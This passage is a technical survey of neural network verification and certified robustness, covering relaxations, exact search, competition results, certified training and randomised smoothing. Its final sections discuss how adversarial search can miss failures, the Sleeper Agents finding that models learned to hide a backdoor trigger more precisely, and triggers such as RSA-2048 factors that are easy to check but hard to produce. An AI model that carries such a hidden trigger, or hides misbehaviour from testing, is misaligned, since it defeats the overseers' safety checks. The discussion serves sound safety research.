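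A second-order cone relaxation takes less computation than a semidefinite one. A simple version constrains only the 2-by-2 blocks of P, requiring that the squared average of ab be at most the average of a² times the average of b². This version allows z₁ to average 1 while x and z₂ average 0, so on its own it proves only that h ≤ 1, which is no better than the interval bound.

| Relaxation | Upper bound on h |
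|---|---|
| Second-order cone, 2-by-2 blocks only | 1 |
| Zonotope | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 1/2 |
| Semidefinite | 1/2 |
| Doubly non-negative | 0 |
| Both neurons jointly | 0 |

Results on one tiny network don't show how these methods rank in general, but they do show which constraint accounts for the difference between them here. A semidefinite relaxation of a whole network also relates layers that are far apart, so the universal barrier, which concerns constraints on limited groups of layers, doesn't directly apply to it. The main obstacle is the size of the matrix P, which has a row and a column for every input and neuron. For the image classifier with 150,528 inputs in the verification competition, that is more than 22 billion entries before counting any neurons. Salman and colleagues also found it unclear how to extend the semidefinite method to other operations, such as taking the maximum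 of a group of values.

### Exact search

An exact verifier settles whether each unstable neuron's input is positive or negative. Once every neuron is settled, the network is linear on the inputs that remain, and linear programming gives the exact answer.

Mixed-integer programming writes this choice as a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input s between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the constraints are

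z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ s − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force z to be 0, and the second makes s at most 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal s. The four constraints therefore describe ReLU exactly. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it gives back the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation, so the gap in that relaxation comes entirely from allowing fractional values of δ.

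Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine logical search with arithmetic. The solver guesses which neurons are on and which are off, and an arithmetic routine checks whether any input could both match those guesses and make the network fail. If no input could, the solver can record which guesses conflicted and avoid that combination later. NeuralSAT, a tool in the verification competitions, works this way. Reluplex, an SMT verifier from 2017, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons, according to Salman and colleagues.

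The most successful current tools use branch and bound:

1. Compute a relaxed bound for the whole input region.
2. If the bound is below the threshold, the region is safe.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat for each half.
4. Stop when every piece is safe or when some input fails.

Splitting h at x = 0 removes its relaxation gap. For x ≥ 0, both neurons output x, so h = x − x = 0. For x ≤ 0, both output 0, so h is again 0. The larger of the two bounds is therefore 0, which is enough to certify the threshold of 0.25, while a single triangle relaxation was not.

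The number of pieces depends on the bounding method. Interval bounds still give h ≤ 1 on the piece from 0 to 1, and on any smaller piece within it, the bound is the width of that piece. To get the bound below 0.25, the tool has to cut the range into at least five pieces, and no finite number of pieces would give exactly 0. A tighter relaxation takes longer per piece but can need far fewer pieces.

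Splitting also resolves the counterexample to the layer-by-layer relaxation. Each first-layer neuron is either on or off, which gives four cases. If both are on, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and f is at least 1. If only one is on, the other contributes 1 and the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 on the remaining term, so f is again at least 1. If both are off, f = 2. The lowest of these bounds is 1, the true minimum.

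Tools can split on inputs or on neurons. Input splitting suits a network like ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but halving the range of each of an image's 3,072 pixel values once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For images, tools usually split on neurons. With 300 unstable neurons there are still 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the method is practical only if the bounds rule out large groups of combinations at once. Mao and colleagues show that, under the stopping rules they define, their strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation. On one family of networks, it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly, a common single-neuron method. They leave a practical algorithm based on it to future work.

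### How hard exact verification is

Whether exact verification is NP-hard or coNP-hard depends on how the question is asked. For ReLU networks with rational weights, if linear inequalities define X and the failures, "Does some input in X make the network fail?" is NP-complete. A failing input is a short proof of "yes" that can be checked quickly. "Is the network safe on all of X?" is coNP-complete because its answer is always the opposite. Researchers know of no kind of short proof that works for every safe network, and most think none exists.

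The hardness comes from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns formulas with v variables and c clauses into networks with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons. Each input between 0 and 1 represents a variable. One way to detect a broken clause is a neuron that outputs ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's terms), which is 0 if at least one term is true. Two more neurons per variable compute

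ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The network has a "failing" input exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT fast too.

If P ≠ NP, no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on every network, so no polynomial-time relaxation can be exact on every network. Whether P = NP is an open question.

Stronger claims used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If true, it would mean that verification takes time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026),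 based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found. Arguments for exponential lower bounds that rely on the hypothesis have lost their support.

The new 3-SAT result doesn't make existing verifiers faster. Expressing a network's weights and arithmetic as a 3-SAT formula makes the problem much larger, which can cancel the gain. Many known algorithms for exact verification still take exponential time, but that doesn't prove every algorithm must. Mao and colleagues' barrier is unaffected because it assumes nothing about how hard 3-SAT is.

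### The 2025 competition

The annual verification competition gives a better idea of how much computation exact proof takes in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark joined the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. Each problem had a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark could total at most six hours. All the tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. The points for right and wrong answers were the same as in 2026. The organisers then rescaled the totals so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, even if it hadn't solved every problem.

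The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs of safety and 1,082 counterexamples. The safeNLP benchmark raises that share, because it supplied 1,080 of the problems and its two sentence classifiers are small, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons each. Without safeNLP, the share is 92%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks, two of which (the vision transformers and VGG-16) are from the extended track.

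| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, though some of those problems allow only one pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the problems for the vision transformers, which have about two thousand times fewer parameters. This is partly because the organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed cases that a simple attack or a simple relaxation could settle. Transformers also multiply internal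 values together, which is harder to relax than ReLU.

Verification times for ACAS Xu originally ranged from seconds to days, and some problems never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The ReluSplitter benchmark also shows that the way a network computes its output matters. It contains existing problems and versions of them in which the networks were rewritten to have more unstable neurons but the same outputs. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the full set.

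### Wrong answers in 2025

Some of the tools' verdicts were wrong, and how many depended on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. Rounding differs between machines, so an input can make a network fail on one machine and barely pass on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation on their own machine and once allowing an error of one in a million. The counts below include answers that reported a violation without a valid counterexample.

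| Tool | Penalised answers, exact check | Penalised answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox's errors are unsurprising because it samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a network as safe if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

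The errors by CORA and NeuralSAT matter more because both tools are meant to give proofs. On SoundnessBench, where every problem has a planted counterexample, CORA reported 18 networks as safe and NeuralSAT reported 12. These 30 false proofs earned full points under the exact check, but with the small tolerance, the penalties rise by 18 for CORA and 12 for NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples.

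Besides its exact and relaxed methods, NNV used one based on conformal prediction, which scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of the 200 problems as safe and won the benchmark under the exact check, although α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200. With the small tolerance, 19 of NNV's 190 answers were wrong and its score fell to zero. Kaulen and colleagues don't state which method produced these answers, but a 10% error rate suggests a statistical method rather than a proof. The competition gives the same 10 points for a probabilistic "safe" as for a proved one, so its scores alone don't show which kind of guarantee a tool provides.

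### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 regular problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving safety in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. The benchmarks had changed, so the slightly lower share doesn't mean the tool got worse.

Vibecheck, a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built over two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. Independent checks of a tool's verdicts are more valuable when AI wrote most of the code, since there may be nobody who knows the code well.

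SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much the compute-heavy search contributes. It runs a standard attack and then computes linear bounds, without any splitting. It solved 1,551 problems, almost half of the total, mostly by finding counterexamples. It proved only 544 networks safe, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. Some of that difference is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

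The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly in X, because if inputs slightly outside X were accepted, two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. If the network's output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers didn't use the counterexample to penalise another tool that had declared the network safe. This protects correct proofs from rounding errors, but a false proof can also escape a penalty if all the known counterexamples are that close to the boundary.

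Eight of the 13 tools had at least one penalised answer. Agate had 955, and its developer attributed invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These totals again mix wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how many unsafe networks the tools declared safe.

A new benchmark measured how often exact search runs out of time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems, or 5%. The problems came from six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to certify. For one pair of classifiers, the time limit could affect which looks safer. The narrower network had proofs for 66.0% of test images and timeouts on 6.6%, while the wider one had proofs for 60.3% and timeouts on 14.3%. If every unfinished image turned out to be safe, the wider network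 would have the higher share of safe images, 74.6% against 72.6%.

In the longer term, the organisers want to require a checkable proof with every "safe" verdict, as they already require a counterexample with every violation. That would catch false "safe" verdicts even when no rival tool finds a failing input.

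## Building systems that are easier to certify

Salman and colleagues tested the triangle relaxation on three digit classifiers. It came close to the true robust error for only one, which had been trained on a relaxed bound. Developers who need a certificate can therefore change the network as well as the verifier.

### Training on the bound

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that is large when the network favours a wrong answer. To make a classifier robust, developers would like to reduce the worst loss that any permitted change to a training image could cause. Computing this worst-case loss is as hard as exact verification, but it lies between two numbers that are easier to compute:

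loss on the worst change an attack finds ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss at the relaxed bound.

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, found by attacking the network, while certified training minimises an upper bound, computed with a relaxation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how to compute the upper bound. For each training image, the relaxation gives a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each wrong label. The loss function uses these bounds in place of the network's actual output, so the loss falls as the guaranteed leads grow.

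A variant of the tiny network shows how this makes a relaxation tighter. Let

h(x) = a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(x),

where x is between −1 and 1 and the weights a and b are at least 0. The interval upper bound on h is a. With a = b = 1, the output is always 0 but the bound is 1. With a = b = 0, the output is still always 0, and the bound is 0 too. If the ordinary loss keeps the output at 0, minimising the bound as well pushes both weights to 0. The bound becomes exact because the network no longer contains two large terms that cancel.

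In a real network, some of those terms help distinguish cats from dogs, so losing them reduces accuracy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, quote Wong and colleagues' observation that their certified training typically constrained networks so heavily that "many filters/weights become identically zero".

### Why loose bounds can train better

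Interval bounds are looser than linear ones, yet the best current training methods for ReLU networks use intervals. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations from earlier research. The first is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN, for example, switches a neuron's lower line from z ≥ 0 to z ≥ s when the top of the neuron's input range passes a certain point, so a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. Interval bounds change smoothly enough to train on. The second is that training on intervals, unlike training on other relaxations, produces networks on which the bounds used in training are fairly tight, so intervals may be good enough for these networks even though they are loose on ordinary ones.

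Training on intervals alone still constrains the network too much. Most recent methods therefore mix the two losses, for instance by minimising

α × (loss at the interval bound) + (1 − α) × (loss on attacks).

Another method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around the worst point an attack finds. Neither method gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. This doesn't affect the soundness of the final certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the full set of permitted changes.

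Melis and colleagues replace the attack part of the loss with a term that trains the network to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as a teacher network gives on the clean one. The teacher has the same design and has already had adversarial training. On one dataset, they varied α from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering it raised accuracy on clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed once α fell below a certain point.

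### What certification costs in accuracy

The table compares teachers and students from Melis and colleagues. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. A change of 2/255 lets each colour value in the image move by up to two of its 255 steps. "Under attack" is the share of images the network still classified correctly after a standard set of attacks, and "certified" is the share for which α,β-CROWN proved that the network classifies the image correctly under every permitted change.

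| Images and permitted change | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

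*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) points out that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, the two are less than one point apart, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by less than a point. The problem is the network itself, which misclassifies almost half of the clean images. The teacher is more accurate, by 20 points on clean images and 5 points under attack, but nobody can prove much about its robustness.

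The "about 0%" figures are based on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds per image. If those ten were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share it could certify would be 26%.

The new method improves on plain interval training, which dates from 2018, much more at 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, well-tuned interval training certifies 56.0% of CIFAR-10 images and the new method certifies 65.1%. At 8/255, the figures are 35.3% and 35.8%, while SortNet, a network with a special non-ReLU design, reaches 40.4%. Kaulen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after retuning four methods, with 300 trials per benchmark, and comparing them at many balances between clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods, including plain interval training, produced some of the best results.

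They also found that researchers commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high as estimates for new images, although the proof for each image is still valid.

A network can also suit one verifier and not another. Maleki and Adibi trained a digit classifier with one semidefinite relaxation and checked it with two verifiers. A linear programming verifier certified 14% of the images, and a verifier based on a different semidefinite relaxation certified 22%. Both verifiers are sound, so a proof from either is enough. Running the linear programming verifier first and the semidefinite one only on the remaining images certified 36% in 72 minutes, compared with 156 minutes for the semidefinite one alone.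 Attacks showed that the classifier was robust on at most 48% of the images.

### Networks with a limit built in

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If L is known, a certificate for an image takes a single run of the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius, measured in ordinary Euclidean distance, as

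(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

With scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and L = 1, no change of length up to about 0.49 can alter the label.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but usually a very large one. If each of twenty layers could double a change, L is about a million and the certified radius is practically zero. Developers therefore build layers with a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. They often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. Training still has to push the scores apart, because tiny gaps between them give tiny certified radii even when L = 1.

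Until recently, most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. Their training method keeps the matrices orthogonal with only a few extra matrix multiplications per update, and their network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting values sideways, which preserves lengths exactly. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, they report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. The design leaves out attention, the central operation in language models, because it has no simple Lipschitz limit.

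### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size or design. The deployed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original network f on every copy, and returns the most common label.

Let pA be a lower limit on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and let pB be an upper limit on the probability of any other label. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote has the same winner for every change to the input of Euclidean length less than

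R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could take one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 steps each.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. Changing the image by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all classifiers that assign A to a noisy copy of the original image with probability pA, the one least likely to assign A after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of assigning A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of δ. This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB = 1 − pA.

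This is also a relaxation, but the proof replaces f with every classifier that has the same pA and pB, rather than enlarging the set of values inside the network, so the size of f doesn't matter. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is valid for all of those classifiers, so a better certificate would have to use more information about f.

### What the smoothing certificate covers

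Given pA and pB, the worst-case guarantee holds for every change shorter than R. But nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it by sampling, which adds statistical error.

The standard procedure uses 100 noisy copies to identify the likely winner and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence limit on pA. It sets pB to 1 − pA and has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the limit on pA is slightly below 0.99, and R falls from 1.16 to about 1.15. With 990 out of 1,000, R would be about 0.99.

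The 0.1% applies to each certificate separately, so a system that issues a million of them could be wrong about 1,000 on average. Reducing this error shrinks the certified radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 3.8σ at an error of 0.1% and 3.5σ at an error of one in a billion. Certifying larger radii takes a huge sample, because the sample has to show that pA is extremely close to 1.

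The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not f, so a developer who certifies the vote but deploys f alone has no guarantee. An attacker may be able to fool f with a change much shorter than R. The deployed vote is itself an approximation, because the theorem describes exact probabilities and a real system uses a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the system abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can still look for changes that make the vote close and force the system to abstain.

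### Recent smoothing results

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. The main improvement since then has been to clean up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before f classifies it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives recent figures for this approach and for its own version, which chooses the noise level separately for each image.

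| ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise for all images, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Same noise for all images, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Low noise can't certify large radii. With 10,000 copies per image, the largest possible radius is about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ = 0.5, which explains the zero. High noise makes many images harder to recognise. Choosing the noise for each image gives one system that does fairly well at every radius, but at each radius in the table one of the two fixed levels does better. At a radius of 1, Sun and colleagues report a relative gain of 17.1% over an earlier adaptive method, with certified accuracy rising from 41% to 48%.

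The certificate is valid only with a proof that an attacker can't change the choice of noise level. A second smoothed classifier provides this proof, and the final radius is the smaller of the two radii. In tests on CIFAR-10, certifying one image took 22.6 seconds on a fast graphics processor, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

Two papers aim to make certification faster. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion approach on ImageNet, though it certifies fewer images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. The method calculates the effect of the noise using a locally linear approximation of the network, so anyone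 who relies on these certificates should check how the guarantee accounts for the approximation error.

### The limits in high dimension

The formula for R doesn't include the number of input values, d, but what R means in practice depends heavily on d. If every value can change by up to r, the total change can have length r√d. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is 388, so a certificate of 1.16 covers changing every value by the same amount only if that amount is less than 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps.

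To certify changes of up to 8/255 in every value of such an image, R would have to be about 12.2. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, this requires σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white. For Gaussian noise, a better proof based only on the class probabilities can't avoid this, because Cohen and colleagues showed that the set of changes certifiable from those probabilities is exactly a Euclidean ball.

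They also point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. If an image has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and R can both double. But √d also doubles, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same.

### Distributionally robust training

Certificates for individual images limit how far each image can move. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017) instead limited how far the whole distribution of inputs can move. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount that inputs must move to turn one distribution into another. In their experiments, they measured each input's movement by squared Euclidean distance.

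Suppose there are 100 equally likely images and the average squared distance they are moved can be at most 0.01. An adversary could move every image by 0.1, or move one image by 1 and leave the other 99 unchanged. A limit of 0.1 per image would allow only the first of these. The training is meant to keep the average loss low under every distribution that the limit on the average allows.

There are infinitely many such distributions, but one number can bound the average loss over all of them. Choose any price γ ≥ 0 for moving an input, let c(x, x₀) be the cost of moving x₀ to x, and define

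φ(x₀) = max over x of [loss(x) − γ·c(x, x₀)].

If the average cost is at most ρ, the average loss is at most

γρ + the average of φ over the original distribution.

The bound holds because the loss after each move is at most φ(x₀) + γ·c(x, x₀), and averaging this inequality gives the bound. Any γ gives a valid bound, just as any feasible multipliers do in linear programming, and the best γ gives the exact worst-case value.

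φ is hard to compute because it is itself a maximum over all inputs. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak, and ordinary gradient methods can find it. For ReLU networks the loss isn't smooth, so there may be several peaks. A search that stops at a lower peak underestimates φ, and the bound may then be false.

The result lies between an average-case and a worst-case guarantee. With ρ = 0, it is an ordinary average. As ρ grows, it covers more distributions, including some with inputs that the original distribution could never produce. A bound based on density ratios gives no limit for those distributions. For any finite ρ, the result still bounds an average, so it can hold even if the system fails badly on some inputs, provided those inputs are rare or far from those the original distribution produces.

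The method took five to ten times as long as ordinary training and matched or beat other defences against imperceptible attacks. It was much weaker as a certificate. A bound for new data needs an extra term for sampling error, and Sinha and colleagues say the resulting bounds may be too large for security-critical use. They left this term out when they plotted their certificates. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they also chose γ without ensuring it was large enough for the single-peak argument.

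### Are small perturbations the right threat?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates for small changes may provide "more security theater than actual security". They point out that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label would get a certificate for every image, and an image that an attacker has already altered can get one too. Brau and colleagues, who favour certification, agree that a confidently wrong model can get a certificate for its wrong answer. In tests, researchers count only images that are both correctly classified and certified, but this check isn't possible in use because the correct labels are unknown.

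A certificate is still informative about an altered image. Kolter and Wong's argument about arriving images applies, so a change within the certified distance can't have altered the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this but object that real attackers have no reason to stay within that distance.

For example, an attacker can rotate or shift a picture, which may change many pixels greatly even though a person sees the same object. An attacker can also use a different measure of distance, and the √d calculation shows how little a Euclidean certificate may then cover. Publishing certificates could even help attackers rule out changes that aren't worth trying. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

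Cullen and colleagues question the argument that even a partial guarantee makes a system safer, because people who see the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They call for research on whether people behave this way but present none of their own.

Brau and colleagues argue that small perturbations matter even without an attacker, because they are the worst case of ordinary noise. A sensor fault or file compression could in principle produce the same change. But they also say that chance rarely produces such changes unless they are large. Small-perturbation certificates are therefore more useful against attackers who must keep their changes small than against accidents.

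The strongest reply is that the methods also work for other kinds of change. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies interval bounds to text models when an attacker can replace words with synonyms, and no sampled substitution broke a certified bound. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adapts the random noise used in smoothing to network traffic. The system withstood attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset, although the attack figure leaves out inputs that the system already got wrong. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses intervals for the weights instead of the inputs, which bounds the loss of every updated network whose weights stay within a chosen range.

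These examples answer the objection for threats that someone can describe precisely, such as a list of synonyms or a range of weights. They don't help with a failure nobody thought to include. Most published certified accuracies are still for small changes in pixels.

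## Searching for failures, and relaxing the search

A certificate requires defining X in advance, but nobody can list every situation in which a capable AI agent might sabotage its operators. Developers mostly search for such situations using human testers, automated attacks or other AI models.

### What a search can prove

One failing input refutes a worst-case guarantee, but a search that finds none doesn't establish the guarantee unless it covers every input. If the inputs are strings of 100 bits, a computer that tests a trillion of them every second for a year will cover about one in 40 billion.

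A search that finds no failures proves there are none only if we can show that it left nothing out. Branch and bound lets us show this because it proves a bound for every region it discards. Gradient attacks and teams of testers come with no such proof, so they may miss failures.

A search that finds nothing can still be evidence that a model has no hidden failure. Suppose half of all models of some kind have a hidden failure, and an attack finds it in 90% of the models that have one. If the attack finds nothing in a model, the chance that the model has a hidden failure drops from 50% to about 9%. But researchers have to measure the 90% on models with known failures, which they have usually planted, and a failure that arose by itself may be harder to find.

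Adversarial training makes this evidence weaker. Developers train the model on the failures they find and then search again. If the second search finds nothing, the failures may be gone, or the model may only have learned to handle that kind of attack. Christiano gives a simple model of the difficulty in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and a thousand times as much computing would find only ten more. A deployed system can run for much longer than any developer can search, so it can reach failures that the search missed.

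### The 2022 injury experiment

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, tried to make a failure rate as low as possible on a harmless task. Christiano had proposed the project. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a 304-million-parameter classifier rejected any sentence in which a character seemed to be injured. They called any injury that the classifier let through a "catastrophe".

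The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand. GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks to produce 12,514 more. Contractors then wrote another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find one failure.

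| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

On ordinary stories, the training made no measurable difference. Of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and one of the intermediate versions missed three. With two misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.26%. Much of this reliability came from a strict threshold, which rejected any example the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This threw out about a quarter of the harmless examples but barely affected the quality of the stories. Ziegler and colleagues recognised that random sampling could hardly tell such classifiers apart, and suggested rare-event methods and semidefinite relaxations as better measures.

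Redwood soon judged the results more harshly. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. After publication, a colleague took about 40 minutes to find a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

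Ziegler suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' examples. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the final attacks, and the classifier was too small to learn much from them. For these reasons, Ziegler doesn't think the project proves that adversarial training can't work.

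Hubinger and colleagues found a more worrying effect in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave when a prompt contained a particular trigger, then searched for prompts without the trigger that produced the same behaviour and trained the models not to misbehave on those. The models stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. This adversarial training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the failure harder to find.

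### Triggers that are easy to recognise but hard to produce

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's example of a failure that a search for inputs would almost certainly miss. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two large prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well unless its input contains those two primes. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to trigger the failure.

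Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so failing inputs exist and the worst-case guarantee is false, though testers can't produce an input that refutes it. Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem either, because the failure rate on random inputs is practically zero. If someone publishes the factors after deployment, they may appear in news articles, and anyone can then paste them into a prompt and trigger the failure.

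A trigger can be even more awkward if nobody knows whether it exists. Hubinger's example was a model triggered by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. An adversary at that time couldn't have shown that such an input existed. In November 2026 mathematicians proved the hypothesis with the help of AI, so this trigger could now appear in ordinary text.

### Undetectable backdoors

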